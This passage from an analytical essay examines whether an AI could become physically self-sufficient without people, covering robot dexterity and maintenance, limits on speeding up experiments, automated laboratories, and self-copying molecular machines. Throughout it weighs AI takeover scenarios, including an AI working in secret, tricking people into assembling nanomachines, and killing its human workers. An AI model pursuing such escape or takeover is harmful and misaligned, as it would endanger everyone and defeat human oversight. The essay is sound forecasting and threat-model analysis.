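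The top model, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 71 out of 100, while the September version of Astra scored 46. Progress is fast, then, although grasping lags behind. Some of it comes from better control software and doesn't require a better model. In a separate experiment with real arms, the same version of Astra stood three bottles upright in five of ten attempts. With improved control software, it succeeded in all ten, and the typical time fell from 16.6 minutes to four.

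### Whether brains or bodies are the limit

In her interview with Lee, Cotra says she thinks humanoid robots' brains are a bigger obstacle than their bodies, as she thinks was the case with self-driving cars. Lee agrees that robots can walk and dance, but he thinks their hands are far behind ours. Picking something up without crushing it takes the right amount of force, and a human hand has the touch sensors to judge this.

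The roboticist Rodney Brooks made a stronger version of this argument in 2025. As Collier summarises it in the interview, robots don't yet have sensors that can record the signals behind human dexterity, so developers can't collect the data a model would need to learn it. Lee also recalls Brooks warning that if a humanoid robot makes a mistake while balancing, it can fall on somebody.

The hardware gap between human and robot hands is large. Inference Magazine cites about 17,000 touch receptors for a human hand, against 17 and 94 sensors for two robot hands. An average man can lift at least 20 kilograms in each hand, while one of the most advanced five-fingered robot hands can hold four. Robot hands' motors are also heavy for the force they produce and work worse as they get smaller, which is a serious drawback in a finger.

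Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, thinks the human hand is the wrong standard for robots, because people do skilled work with much cruder equipment. Operators have handled radioactive material with remote manipulators since the late 1940s, and others have built underwater structures with remote-controlled submersibles and performed surgery through machines. Amputees farm and weld with split hooks, which have two rigid, cable-operated fingers and no sense of touch. Binder also argues that machines won't have to hold tools made for human fingers, since a drill can be built into the arm.

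These examples show convincingly that a mind can make up for a poor hand, but they are weaker evidence that it can make up for limitations in the rest of the body. A farmer with a hook still has human legs and balance, and often another hand, and can feel some of the resistance through the cable and harness. Binder says that remote manipulators were worth using only where a person could not go, so their use shows that the work was possible but not that it was quick or cheap.

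A better test is to have a person and an AI control the same machine. If the person does much better, the machine can do more than the AI is able to make it do. That was the result with the robot dog and the vacuum cleaner. In the shirt-folding study, the model had already caught up with the people. But those people, who were experts, failed about one time in five at a job they could surely have done by hand almost every time. This was their first attempt with these arms, so they would probably have improved with practice, but some of the difficulty must have come from the arms or the controls.

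A commenter on Inference Magazine's article went further, arguing that since people can learn to teleoperate an unfamiliar robot in hours, an AI far smarter than people should be able to do at least as well. Robots would then be only as limited as teleoperated machines are today, and nobody would need to solve robot learning separately. This seems right, though the shirt-folding results suggest that today's teleoperated machines can be quite limited too.

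Physical Intelligence's robots fold laundry, peel vegetables and make espresso without humanlike touch, which also counts against the strong claim that robots need it. But cloth and cardboard tolerate imprecise handling. Language models do worst at precise handling, which much of the repair work in a chip factory would presumably require. As the previous section explained, if robots couldn't maintain even one layer of the AI production stack, the rest would stop.

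Cotra wants to know whether someone could build a great robot hand for $100 million. If so, robot hands are poor mainly because good ones aren't yet profitable, and an AI with money could fix that. If nobody knows how to build one, the AI would have to do hardware research, which means building prototypes and testing them until they wear out. Lee's argument depends more on durability than on dexterity. He thinks bad hands might be tolerable if robots were cheap and reliable enough, since people could redesign the world's machines with bigger knobs.

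### From a working prototype to everyday use

Lee contrasts a human body, which can work for decades and heal its own cuts, with a robot that might cost a million dollars, run for an hour or two on a battery and need repairs after a few days. He says a robot whose elbow motor wears out every week won't make economic sense, however well it works between repairs.

Binder calculates that a $30,000 robot replacing a $30-an-hour worker around the clock would pay for itself in six weeks. At the slower speeds Epoch AI gives, it would take 18 to 60 weeks, not counting repairs. A robot that lasted several years would still be an excellent investment, but one that broke down beyond repair after three months would never pay for itself.

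An AI trying to survive without people would need its robots to repair one another faster than they broke down, though the AI wouldn't have to make a profit. Suppose each robot needs a repair after 168 hours of work, and a person could do the repair in ten hours. A robot three to ten times slower would take 30 to 100 hours, so repairs would use up 18% to 60% of the robots' working time. If the robots broke down twice as often, the slowest ones could not make repairs fast enough. Lee grants that an AI that needed only a thousand robots could manage even if they broke down every week, but he doubts that a thousand would be enough.

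Even Starship's delivery robots, which have no hands and do a far easier job than this, spread much more slowly than Lee expected. Thin profits probably explain part of that, and they are weak evidence of what an AI could do if it cared more about self-sufficiency than money. But the robots' need for maintenance would be an obstacle for an AI as well as for a business.

Self-driving cars show how hard it is to predict how long the last gains in reliability will take. Lee says that ten years ago Waymo's software already handled 99% of situations correctly, and nobody could tell how long it would take to reach 99.99%. If a job has 100 steps and each succeeds 99% of the time, independently of the others, the whole job succeeds only 37% of the time. At 99.99% per step, it succeeds 99% of the time. A robot that notices its mistakes and tries again can do better than this, which is one reason the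 practice in Amin and colleagues' method is valuable. But π0.7 scores 60% to 80% on new tasks, far below the 99% Lee gives for Waymo ten years ago.

Waymo did eventually get driverless taxis working, and Cotra can fairly cite it as a case where better software solved most of the problem. A robot in a fenced-off power plant would also face fewer pedestrians and regulators than a taxi does. But driving is a single skill that rarely involves touching anything, whereas maintaining a power plant takes hundreds of different skills, almost all of which involve touching things.

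General-purpose robots are only starting to go through this process. In October 2026, Physical Intelligence opened its latest models to outside companies, which can train them on recordings of their own jobs (*Frontier Models for Every Robot*, 2026). The service is still a trial, and some early users had trouble with network connections. One existing partner already uses the company's AI in a robot that folds clothes at a San Francisco laundry (中村, *AIの土台を作る企業、現場で育てる企業*, 2026). Physical Intelligence had no revenue when Dina (2026) reported on its fundraising in *Physical Intelligence in talks at $20bn with no revenue yet*, and the company said that real-world applications "are not easy".

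Commercially successful robots might still leave an AI dependent on people. Lee expects companies to prefer specialised machines, such as arms bolted to a factory floor, because they are cheaper and last longer than humanoids. However widely these machines spread, people would still have to bring them parts and repair them. Lee therefore watches humanoids in particular, and says he would take rapid growth in their numbers, even with mediocre hands, as a sign that he was wrong.

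## How far fast thinking can replace slow experiments

An AI might design a robot elbow in an afternoon, but to find out whether the elbow would last for years, someone, or some machine, would have to build it and run it until it failed. If it failed too early, the AI would have to change the design and test again. Faster thinking shortens the design work directly, but it shortens the testing only if it leads to fewer or quicker tests.

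### Why tests take time

Some tests are slow because the process they measure is slow. Concrete hardens over weeks, so engineers usually measure its strength after 28 days. Metal parts crack after many cycles of loading and unloading. If a part has to survive a billion cycles and a machine loads it 20 times a second, the test takes about 19 months. Other machines load metal 20,000 times a second and finish in 14 hours, but they can heat the metal, and the test is too short for much rust to form. The quick test is therefore less informative about a part that will spend ten years in salty air.

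Experimenters also have to wait for what they want to test to be made. *Contra EY*, a 2022 post on the forum LessWrong, quotes a commenter who says that a complex chip takes about 14 to 24 weeks to get through a factory, even with all the machines in place. If an AI needed ten prototypes, each correcting the last, manufacturing alone would take 2.7 to 4.6 years. The commenter expects a superintelligent AI could speed up the factory, but it would have to design and install faster machines first.

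The ten prototypes take so long because they come one after another. *Serial time* is the part of a project that must happen in sequence and that extra workers or machines can't shorten. How much of a project is serial depends partly on how much equipment there is. Suppose an engineer wants to know the temperature at which a glue fails, to the nearest of 64 steps, and each test takes a month. With one test rig, the best method is to test the middle of the range, discard half of it and repeat, which takes six months. With 63 rigs, the engineer can test every boundary between the steps at once and finish in one month. Seven rigs would take two months. The faster methods use more tests in total, so they suit an AI that has plenty of rigs but little time.

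Running experiments in parallel only works when the engineer knows in advance what to vary. If a glue fails because of an impurity that nobody suspected, the next experiment depends on discovering that impurity, so nobody could have planned it earlier, however many rigs they had.

Adding volunteers can shorten some of the waiting in a vaccine trial, but not all of it. Moderna made its first batch of COVID-19 vaccine 45 days after scientists sequenced the virus, but US regulators authorised the vaccine about 11 months after the sequencing. In the final trial, some 30,000 volunteers received two injections 28 days apart, and the researchers then waited until enough of them had caught the disease to compare the vaccine with a placebo. More volunteers would have shortened the wait for cases, but not the 28 days between injections.

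Institutions also add delays. Blekhman's *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)* lists ethics and biosafety approvals, legal agreements to share data and materials, and peer review, which take months and sometimes years. An AI that controlled its own laboratory could ignore most of these, but it would still have to wait the 28 days.

### The limit on the speed-up

A simple formula gives the length of a project when thinking gets faster and experiments don't:

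total time = thinking time / speed-up + experiment time

In a hypothetical ten-year project, people spend seven years thinking and three years waiting for experiments. If an AI does the thinking 100 times faster, the seven years shrink to 26 days, but the experiments still take three years, so the project takes about 3.1 years. If the AI also halves the experiment time, the project takes about 1.6 years.

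| Speed of thinking | Experiments take 3 years | Experiments take 1.5 years | Experiments take 0.3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as now | 10 years | 8.5 years | 7.3 years |
| 10 times faster | 3.7 years | 2.2 years | 1.0 year |
| 100 times faster | 3.1 years | 1.6 years | 0.4 years |
| 1,000 times faster | 3.0 years | 1.5 years | 0.3 years |

Once thinking is 100 times faster, more speed saves almost no time. In the first column, going from 100 to 1,000 times faster saves about three weeks, while cutting the experiment time by a tenth saves more than three months.

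Thinking accounts for much more of the bottleneck in some fields than in others. Duraisamy (2025), in *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, guesses that deep thought and routine mathematical work make up perhaps 90% of the bottleneck in pure mathematics, where checking some proofs takes milliseconds, and that AI could plausibly make the field ten times faster. A tenfold speedup is also the most the formula allows if the other 10% doesn't get faster. Experiments make up a larger share of the bottleneck in laboratory sciences, so the maximum speedup there is lower.

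Both sides of the dispute can accept the formula, since it is only arithmetic, but they disagree about whether experiments would still take nearly as long as they do now. Experiment time is roughly the number of rounds of testing multiplied by the length of a round, where each round depends on the one before. A more intelligent experimenter might need fewer rounds and might find ways to shorten each one.

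### Learning more from less data

The best-known argument that a superintelligence would need very few observations is Eliezer Yudkowsky's short story *That Alien Message* (2008). In it, people on an Earth with an average IQ of 140 notice that the stars are flickering, one each second. The flickers encode a picture of about four million bits, and another picture arrives every ten years. Between pictures, physicists work out the laws of the universe that the pictures come from, and by the fifth picture they can predict almost exactly what they will see. That universe turns out to contain the computer on which Earth is running. Its inhabitants think so slowly that the humans have half a billion years to outwit them in what is only three days for the aliens.

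Yudkowsky argues that even Einstein made very poor use of the evidence he had. He claims that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would be considering general relativity as a hypothesis by the third frame. He accepts that limited data limits what anyone can learn, but thinks humans fall far short of that limit. On average, one bit can eliminate at most half of the remaining possibilities, weighted by their probability. Twenty well-chosen bits could therefore pick one hypothesis out of a million, and a single webcam frame contains millions of bits.

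The computational physicist who writes as titotal objects that most of those bits are useless for the purpose. After twenty frames of a falling apple, the twenty-first adds almost nothing. The gravitational pull between two apples in the same picture is billions of times weaker than the push of a light breeze, so no video could show it. Measuring the attraction between two objects takes an experiment designed for it. Henry Cavendish's, in the 18th century, needed a 160-kilogram ball, a very sensitive balance and an enclosure to keep out the wind. To illustrate the objection, titotal asks readers to look for signs of relativity in pictures of an apple and some grass, then reveals that both are computer graphics made without any law of gravity in the code.

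Yudkowsky claimed only that the AI would consider relativity, not that it would be confident in it, so titotal's argument does not quite refute him. But an engineer needs enough confidence in a hypothesis to build something based on it. Still, titotal concedes that a real AI would have far more to go on than a few pictures, and that with the same experimental results as people, it would work out the laws of physics much faster.

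The objection still applies to an AI that has read everything. Suppose it had ten years of records from a chip factory. The records would not show what happens above a certain temperature if the operators had never run the furnace that hot. And if they had always changed two settings together, the AI could not tell from the records which one mattered. It might guess correctly from its knowledge of chemistry. Otherwise, somebody would have to change one setting and observe the result.

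### Doing without some of the tests

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make a more practical argument in *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, which accompanies *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, their 2025 book about the dangers of superintelligence. They grant that minds thinking a thousand times faster would not necessarily invent things a thousand times faster, but they expect such minds to notice that experiments were the bottleneck and to work on it.

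An AI might need fewer rounds of experiments if it realised that old observations already contain the answer, or if it investigated many questions in one complicated experiment and untangled the results afterwards. It might also take its ten best guesses and build a device that works whichever of them is right. GPS satellites reportedly carried two clock settings, one with Einstein's correction and one without. An AI might also shorten each round by finding a quicker test that is just as reliable, or by running many crude tests side by side. People already do some of this when testing is expensive. Software engineers try things constantly because a failed attempt wastes little, whereas the designers of a space probe think much harder before launch and equip it for experiments they may only think of later.

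This shows that people can replace some testing with thinking, and that they do so less than they could because their thinking is slow and expensive. An AI that could do a century of human thinking quickly and cheaply would do so more often. The designers of a space probe avoid repeated launches by thinking, but they still experiment on the probe before launch by shaking it, freezing it and putting it in a vacuum chamber.

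Yudkowsky and Soares also cite the Human Genome Project, which finished two years ahead of its fifteen-year schedule. Most of the mapping took place in the final two years, with better methods and machines. But the project still took thirteen years, and much of the earlier work went into developing the tools that made the late acceleration possible. An AI might design such tools far sooner, but it would still have to get them built and working.

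Their Einstein example has a similar weakness. They argue that careful thinkers could tell he was right before the eclipse photographs of 1919, because his theory explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit that Newton's did not. That seems right, but astronomers had already spent a very long time measuring that orbit for other reasons. An AI would benefit from old data in this way when the right data happened to exist, and there is no general way to know how often that would be the case.

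Better simulation could replace many experiments, since physicists already know the basic laws that govern glue, steel and proteins, but it is hard to calculate what follows from those laws. An exact description of 50 interacting quantum particles, each with two possible states, requires about a million billion numbers, and each extra particle doubles that. So scientists use approximations, and have to check them against experiments to see where they fail.

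AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, shows that a good approximation can give in minutes an answer that used to take months in a laboratory. But DeepMind trained it on protein structures that scientists had spent decades working out by experiment. *Contra EY* objected in 2022 that AlphaFold predicted only one stable shape per protein and left out metals and other attached molecules. Later versions do include many of these molecules, as someone replying to the post more or less expected. The same person made the better point that an engineer doesn't need to predict every protein and can choose designs whose behaviour is easy to predict.

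That helps an AI a great deal when it can design something from scratch, but less when it has to maintain the valves and furnaces people have already installed in a power plant or chip factory.

### The case for decades of trial and error

*Contra EY* answers Yudkowsky with the history of inventions. People have built some remarkable things quickly. Lockheed designed and built a new fighter aircraft in 143 days during the Second World War, and Apple took 290 days to get from the first iPod designs to the shops. But these projects relied on decades of earlier work. Truly new technologies took much longer:

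- The Wright brothers built a successful aeroplane in four years, and the first mass-produced one came 23 years later.
- Submarines took 63 years to go from a working prototype to one that could sink a warship.
- LEDs took at least 30 years to develop from an experiment into useful lighting.

*Contra EY* concludes that an AI, however intelligent, would need at least 30 years to replace the people in its supply chains with robots, because it would have to rely on people for physical work until then.

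These histories are a poor guide to serial time because they give only the years from start to finish, not how people spent them. For much of the 63 years, hardly anybody was working on submarines. Inventors also waited for money, customers, better steel or an idea, and an AI could shorten many of those waits. If LEDs needed 20 rounds of testing that lasted a month each, only about 20 months of the 30 years were serial. Nobody has done that count for LEDs or anything else on the list, so 30 years could be far too long an estimate of the serial time. It might also be too short for something harder than an LED, such as an entire industry that runs without people.

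The replies on the forum were no more rigorous. One commenter doubted that humanity would survive a year after the release of an AI that could plan as well as most accountants. The commenter promised a detailed argument, but seemed to have deactivated the account by the time another reader asked about it. Another commenter made a more important point. An AI would need plenty of trial and error, but would probably get through it much faster than people do if people cooperated. Having to work in secret could be a serious constraint. In the glue example, an AI with willing partners would have 63 rigs, while an AI in hiding may have only one.

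### Learning from real use

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect slow progress for a different reason. In their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they argue that many of the limits on AI's power lie outside the AI, so an AI cannot remove them by improving its own design. Developers have to turn models into products, people have to learn to use the products, and organisations and laws have to change. Each step has its own speed limit. Narayanan still expects AI to be as transformative as electricity or the internet, according to Prospect.

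One of these limits works much like a slow experiment. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Cotra and Narayanan discuss systems such as self-driving cars, which can learn from unusual situations only after meeting them on real roads. Narayanan thinks AI can learn to handle such situations, but that much of the learning has to happen inside real organisations doing real work. Mistakes can be expensive, so people let the system try things only gradually. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* concludes that AI can improve only as fast as deployment cycles and field trials allow.

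Cotra asks whether AI could learn most of what it needs from games, code and simulations, where data are easy to get, and then apply it to messier tasks. Narayanan agrees that such transfer would be strong evidence against his speed limit, as would convincing simulations. An agent that could reliably do something like plan a wedding would also convince him, even if it were too slow and expensive to sell, because he expects costs to fall.

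The tests described in the previous section have since provided some evidence of the sort of transfer Cotra had in mind. GPT-6 Astra beat specialised robot models on simulated handling tasks without any training on robot data, though it was slow and very expensive. But the tests took place in simulation, and the model failed about a quarter of the time, so it doesn't meet Narayanan's standard of reliability.

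Cotra also points out that AI takes a long time to reach every job because the most cautious hospitals and law firms set the pace, whereas a dangerous use has to happen only once. An AI running its own laboratory would not need to persuade cautious institutions to adopt it. This weakens Narayanan and Kapoor's argument as a reason to expect a delay in takeover scenarios, since much of the speed limit they describe comes from caution, habit and regulation. The rest comes from the need to encounter rare failures before learning from them, which would slow down a hostile AI as well.

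The two sides start from different premises. Yudkowsky and Soares assume that existing data already contain many of the answers, and that a clever experimenter can run most of the remaining tests in parallel or replace them. *Contra EY* assumes that each new technology brings surprises that people discover only by building it. Narayanan and Kapoor assume that the most useful knowledge comes from ordinary use, which nobody can speed up. Each assumption could be right about different things. Existing data and calculation might be enough to choose a material for a robot's elbow, but it might take a year in a real mine to learn how dust gets into the joint.

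### What automated laboratories have sped up

If machines could both plan and run experiments, an AI would not have to wait for people to do the lab work. The best-known early attempt at this was the A-Lab in Berkeley, California, where robots mix powders, heat them in furnaces and examine the products with X-rays. Software suggests the recipes and, when one fails, tries another. In 2023 the lab's creators announced that it had made 41 of 58 target compounds in 17 days, and described the 41 as new materials.

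The lab's robots worked quickly, but people had to find out what they had made. The chemists Robert Palgrave, Leslie Schoop and their colleagues examined the X-ray data and concluded that the lab had discovered no new materials. The software's analysis of the measurements was often wrong. It also treated different kinds of atom as neatly ordered when they were probably mixed at random, as in compounds chemists already knew. The lab's creators later published a correction.

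Later laboratories have avoided some of the waiting. In 2025, researchers at North Carolina State University described a system that makes tiny light-emitting crystals in a continuous flow of chemicals. Earlier versions set up one reaction, waited for it to finish and measured the result. The new one keeps changing the mixture and takes a measurement every half second, so it produces at least ten times as much data in the same time. This is an example of shortening each round by redesigning the experiment, as Yudkowsky and Soares suggest.

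A group at MIT used another system in 2025 to search for a better fuel-cell catalyst. In three months, the system tried more than 900 chemical recipes, about ten a day, and ran 3,500 tests. The best recipe combined eight elements and delivered 9.3 times as much power per dollar as pure palladium. The system used cameras to detect problems and suggested fixes, but people still did most of the troubleshooting.

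In the largest of these examples, from early 2026, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks let GPT-5 design experiments for an automated laboratory that makes proteins without living cells. The model tried more than 36,000 mixtures in six consecutive rounds, with an average of about 6,000 tested side by side in each round. It cut the cost of making one protein by about 40% compared with the previous best method. People still prepared and loaded the chemicals and improved the procedures.

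All of these laboratories study processes that take between seconds and days and can be repeated in small containers. None had to test whether a bearing survives five years of use. They also depended on people for the physical work that is hardest for robots, so an AI that relied on them would still need people. They do show that a few successive rounds of experiments can be enough when the goal is easy to measure and the equipment already exists.

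### Estimating one technology at a time

Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) makes a proposal that could turn these arguments into estimates. It argues that people have thought hard about how capable AI might become, but hardly at all about how difficult particular technologies would be to develop. As an example, it quotes Cotra's prediction that within a year or two, a civilisation of superhuman AIs would probably invent things such as molecular nanotechnology or spacecraft that travel near the speed of light.

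Epoch AI wants researchers to choose one technology, define it precisely and state their assumptions about the AI, such as how many copies there are, how fast they think and which machines they control. They would then estimate how long that AI would take to develop the technology, or what resources it would need, and vary the assumptions to see how the estimate changes. Epoch AI says almost nobody is doing this, and it can name only one public example, Binder's study of how quickly robots could build solar power.

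Economic forecasts don't fill this gap. A model might predict that AI would make the economy grow ten times faster without predicting when anyone could build a particular weapon or a robot factory that needs no staff. Epoch AI is also unconvinced by comparisons with fruit flies, whose populations can double in days. The flies prove that physical things can multiply that fast, but not that machines will.

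Epoch AI cites past successes in response to the objection that the future is too uncertain for such work. Konstantin Tsiolkovsky calculated in 1903 that liquid fuel could get a rocket into space, 41 years before one got there. Arthur C. Clarke described communication satellites about 19 years early. Epoch AI admits that it chose examples that worked out. The examples also support only part of the proposal, because both men showed that something was possible, which is easier than estimating how long it would take to develop or how many tests would fail along the way.

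Epoch AI responds to another objection, that nobody can model a superintelligence, by suggesting that we start with something easier to imagine, such as a billion AIs that each match the best human experts at nearly all mental work. If these could develop a technology within a few years, a billion smarter ones surely could too. If they could not, a superintelligence might still succeed, but we would learn which extra abilities it would need. For a robot elbow or a chip factory, such a study would have to list the tests that nobody can skip, which of them depend on the results of others, and how long each one takes.

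## Whether an AI could build self-copying molecular machines

An ordinary industrial base is slow to build because each product depends on many others. Robots need motors, motors need copper wire, and making the wire requires mines, smelters and lorries. Molecular nanotechnology would remove most of these dependencies. A machine the size of a bacterium that could copy itself using material from the air and energy from sunlight would not need separate mines, factories or power stations, and an AI would need only one such machine to start.

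Self-copying molecular machines would be too small to notice and would need no human staff, as the opening section explained. *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* predicts that they would let an AI kill everyone before anyone could respond. It estimates that a laboratory would need a few weeks to make the biological starting material, and that the first machines would need a few days to multiply. The machines would also be a better computing material than chips, so the first AI to build them would become far more intelligent than its rivals.

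An AI with all of this could kill its human workers and lose nothing. But the essay describes a finished technology and gives no evidence that anyone could build it. It also assumes the AI is already mildly superintelligent, because a less capable AI could not design the first machines.

### Drexler's proposal and Smalley's objections

The idea comes from the engineer K. Eric Drexler, who popularized it in his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*. Chemists normally mix molecules in a liquid or gas and let them collide at random. Drexler proposed machines that would hold a reactive molecule and press it against a chosen spot so that it bonds only there, a process called mechanosynthesis. A tiny factory would have computers to control the work, conveyors to carry parts, and arms of various sizes to join small parts into larger ones. Its products could include another tiny factory.

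Drexler expected these factories to be extremely productive, because small parts can move back and forth much faster than large ones. He calculated that an arm could carry out about a million steps a second, as reliably as a computer flips its switches. A typical bacterium contains about 100 billion atoms. If each step placed two atoms, an arm taking one step a second would need about 1,600 years to build something with as many atoms as a bacterium, while an arm working at Drexler's speed would need about 14 hours.

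Richard Smalley, who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, thought self-copying molecular machines were physically impossible. In 2001 he gave two reasons, which he called "fat fingers" and "sticky fingers". A machine would have to control many atoms at once during a reaction, and fingers made of atoms would be too big to fit around them all. The atoms would also stick to the fingers instead of staying where the machine put them.

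Drexler and Smalley debated this in letters that Baum (2003) introduced in *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'*. Drexler replied that his machines had no fingers of the kind Smalley described. They would position whole molecules, in which bonds between neighbouring atoms hold each atom in place. Enzymes and ribosomes, the molecular machinery of living cells, already build molecules without fingers.

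Smalley agreed that enzymes can do precise chemistry, but said that the ones we know about need water, and that nothing that works in water can make a crystal of silicon, or steel, or most of the other materials that modern technology uses. If Drexler's machines worked without water, he said, they would need chemistry that nobody had discovered. Drexler answered that his machines would contain no enzymes, and that holding the molecules in the right position would do the job that water and enzymes do in a cell. He said it would also prevent most unwanted reactions, because the wrong molecules would never meet.

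In his last letter, Smalley accepted that pushing two molecules together would cause a reaction, but said it would usually be the wrong one. He had seen no convincing argument that more than "a very, very short list" of reactions would work reliably this way. This is a much better objection than the one about fingers, but the two men could not have settled it by letter, because somebody had to try the reactions and count how many worked.

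The forum post *grey goo is unlikely* also points out that a microscopic machine couldn't work like an ordinary 3D printer, because heat spreads too quickly over tiny distances for it to melt one spot and keep the next one cool. This isn't a problem for Drexler's machines, which don't need to melt anything. Its other objection, about materials, applies to more designs. A shortage of iron often limits the growth of bacteria and algae, and a machine that needed something rarer would have trouble multiplying outdoors. An AI could supply the rare material itself, but then it would still need mines.

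### What laboratories had achieved by 2023

Yudkowsky's best-known version of the scenario has "diamondoid bacteria" that multiply in the atmosphere, get into everyone's blood and kill on a timer. Diamondoid materials are stiff and strong, with a structure like diamond's. *"Diamondoid bacteria" nanobots* (2023), by titotal, the physicist who criticised Yudkowsky's falling apple example, examines how far research on such machines had got.

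Only one project had seriously tried to build a molecular factory by placing individual atoms. Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle started the Nanofactory Collaboration in the early 2000s. They planned to place a few atoms, then build complicated structures, then build many of these at once, and finally build a factory that could copy itself. They expected to finish everything but the factory by 2023 and to sell factories by 2030.

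Nearly all the work was theoretical. In one simulation, a tool was supposed to leave a pair of carbon atoms on a diamond surface. One version of the tool failed four times out of five and another failed every time, because the carbon came away with the tool. A later paper claimed that the tool worked every time in a better simulation, which titotal found hard to believe. The calculations also showed that two tools would stick to each other if they met.

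The one experimental team, under Philip Moriarty at the University of Nottingham, gave up on diamond after ten months, having produced only a few blurred images. The team's microscope scanned the surface with a very fine tip, which kept losing its shape. On silicon, the researchers could repair the tip by pressing it into the surface. Diamond was too hard for that, so they had to move the tip to a piece of metal, repair it there and bring it back. They moved to silicon, where they made a tiny mechanical switch. A theorist, or an AI that had read only theorists' work, probably could not have predicted the trouble with the tip.

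Other laboratories had done impressive work, but none of it came close to a self-copying machine. IBM researchers spelled "IBM" in xenon atoms in 1990. Chemists later built single-molecule cars that would take about eight years to cross a finger at top speed. Moriarty told titotal that nobody had yet used a microscope tip to assemble even a rudimentary three-dimensional structure.

From all this, titotal guessed that molecular factories were at least 60 years away at the current rate of research, if they were possible at all. This is only a guess, but the optimists' guesses were too early. In 1995 Drexler suggested 2015, and in 1999 Yudkowsky expected the technology by 2010 at the latest.

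### Progress since then

titotal's review called this line of research "fairly dead". Freitas and Merkle have since revived it with a large team at CBN Nano Technologies, a company in Ottawa, and the results are much better than any titotal could report at the time.

The company reversed the usual microscope setup. It builds on a flat piece of silicon and scatters identical, specially designed molecules on the surface opposite. These molecules replace the single sharp tip, which keeps changing shape. Each molecule can both image the building site and carry out one reaction there. Biostasis' *Mechanosynthesis* reports that in the earliest of these experiments, the researchers removed single hydrogen atoms from the silicon in 27 of 28 attempts.

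They then moved on to adding atoms. In *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026) report placing a pair of carbon atoms at a chosen site in 184 of 197 attempts (93%). Their largest pattern was an X made of nine pairs. They could also add a second pair to one already in place, making a chain of four carbon atoms. In *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication*, Blue, Morin and colleagues (2026) describe a tool that removes silicon atoms. It worked in all 163 attempts, 100 of them at −196°C, which is much easier to maintain than the −269°C that the other experiments needed. One attempt left a stray atom behind, which the researchers noticed and removed.

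A self-copying machine is still a very long way off. The largest of these patterns has 18 carbon atoms, and the longest connected chain has four. Each molecule can deliver its carbon only once, and then the researchers have to find a fresh one. People built the microscope and vacuum chamber that do this work, and the microscope cannot make any of its own parts.

The chance of an error would grow quickly with the number of steps. Cowie and colleagues built two four-atom chains side by side in four steps, with success rates of 93%, 97%, 92% and 84%. If the steps are independent, the whole sequence works about 70% of the time. A machine could fail only about once in 1.4 million steps to have an even chance of completing a million steps without a mistake. It could tolerate more errors if it could find and correct them, but each check would take time.

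The company hopes to sell this technology and keeps the underlying data private. Even Biostasis, a cryonics website whose readers hope that molecular machines will one day revive frozen bodies, lists independent replication among the things missing.

Biostasis argues that the experiments substantially support Drexler against Smalley, and it is clearly right about Smalley's objection about fingers. The carbon doesn't stick to the tool, and the reaction happens without water. The experiments provide much less evidence about the argument in Smalley's last letter. A few reactions now work reliably, but nobody knows whether that number will grow to the hundreds a factory might need.

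### Whether the first design could work

An AI that had to spend years on this sort of work would need a laboratory, and probably people to run it. In Yudkowsky's scenario, the AI avoids this by emailing designs to commercial laboratories, which send the products to someone it has paid or tricked into mixing them. Mixing them produces a crude machine that can build better ones.

*Making Nanobots isn't a one-shot process, even for an artificial superintelligence*, a post on LessWrong, argues that an AI's first design would not work because nobody has measured how the parts of a molecular machine behave. Even an AI that can learn a lot from a little data needs some data. By contrast, engineers can design a circuit board that works the first time because others have already tested every component on it. The AI could not get the data secretly by slipping extra measurements into unrelated research,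 because it would need measurements of the particular molecules in its design.

The post grants that physicists know the relevant laws, but as the previous section explained, exact calculations quickly become impossible and approximations need checking. The Ottawa experiments show that theory can already suggest which design to try but can't yet replace testing it. For a tool to leave carbon on a surface, the carbon's bond to the tool has to break while its bond to the surface holds. Cowie and colleagues calculated that the two bonds were almost equally strong, which made it hard to predict which would break. In the experiment, the bond to the tool nearly always broke. On bare silicon, however, Blue and colleagues found that the same tool left its carbon behind only 54% of the time. They also expected from calculated bond strengths that a redesigned tool would remove silicon instead, and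 it did so every time.

A commenter on the post replied that people in 2008 had used the same argument to doubt that even a superintelligence could predict the shapes of proteins. AlphaFold, which is not a superintelligence, has since done so. This is a good reason to distrust claims about what a superintelligence can't calculate. But AlphaFold was trained on measurements of proteins, and nobody has a comparable collection for the machines Drexler has in mind.

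Another commenter quoted Drexler's answer that engineers have always built things they didn't fully understand. Nobody can predict the swirls of water inside a pipe, but the tap still works. Similarly, an AI could allow generous safety margins for whatever it couldn't calculate. The post's author replied that engineers find such dependable designs by experiment. Neither side could offer much more than intuition. The second commenter would not bet either way at even odds on a superintelligence succeeding on its first try, but would choose "yes" if forced.

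The post seems right about the first attempt, but an AI with a laboratory could try again. The argument therefore shows only that the AI would need somewhere to experiment, which might take it months or decades.

### The argument from living cells

Bacteria are small, copy themselves and run on whatever they find around them, which shows that self-copying machines of this size are possible. Even titotal puts the chance that something more impressive than bacteria is possible at above 95%. An AI might also start with biology and never build Drexler's machines, since cells already do most of the difficult things on his list.

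But bacteria can't make chips, which are what a self-sufficient AI needs most. *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure* says that an AI could not move its computations into living material. The LessWrong post says only that this would take a great deal of research, because the AI would have to get cells to form a communication network, run complicated software and connect to the internet. Smalley's objection about silicon and steel applies here too.

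An AI could instead use cells as a first step towards machines made of harder materials. Drexler suggested starting with molecular machines that work in liquid and using them to build better ones. In titotal's view, this would not solve the difficult chemistry, because two tools that stick together would do so whether a microscope or a biological arm held them, and the arm would hold them less steadily.

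Living cells prove that small self-copying machines can exist, but not that such machines can replace a chip factory. They also don't show how long designing such machines would take. Evolution took billions of years, though it worked without a goal or plan.

### A million superintelligences

In the comments on titotal's review, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo complained that it answered the wrong question. He agreed that ordinary research probably wouldn't produce molecular factories in our lifetimes, but he wanted to know whether a million superintelligences could do it in a few years.

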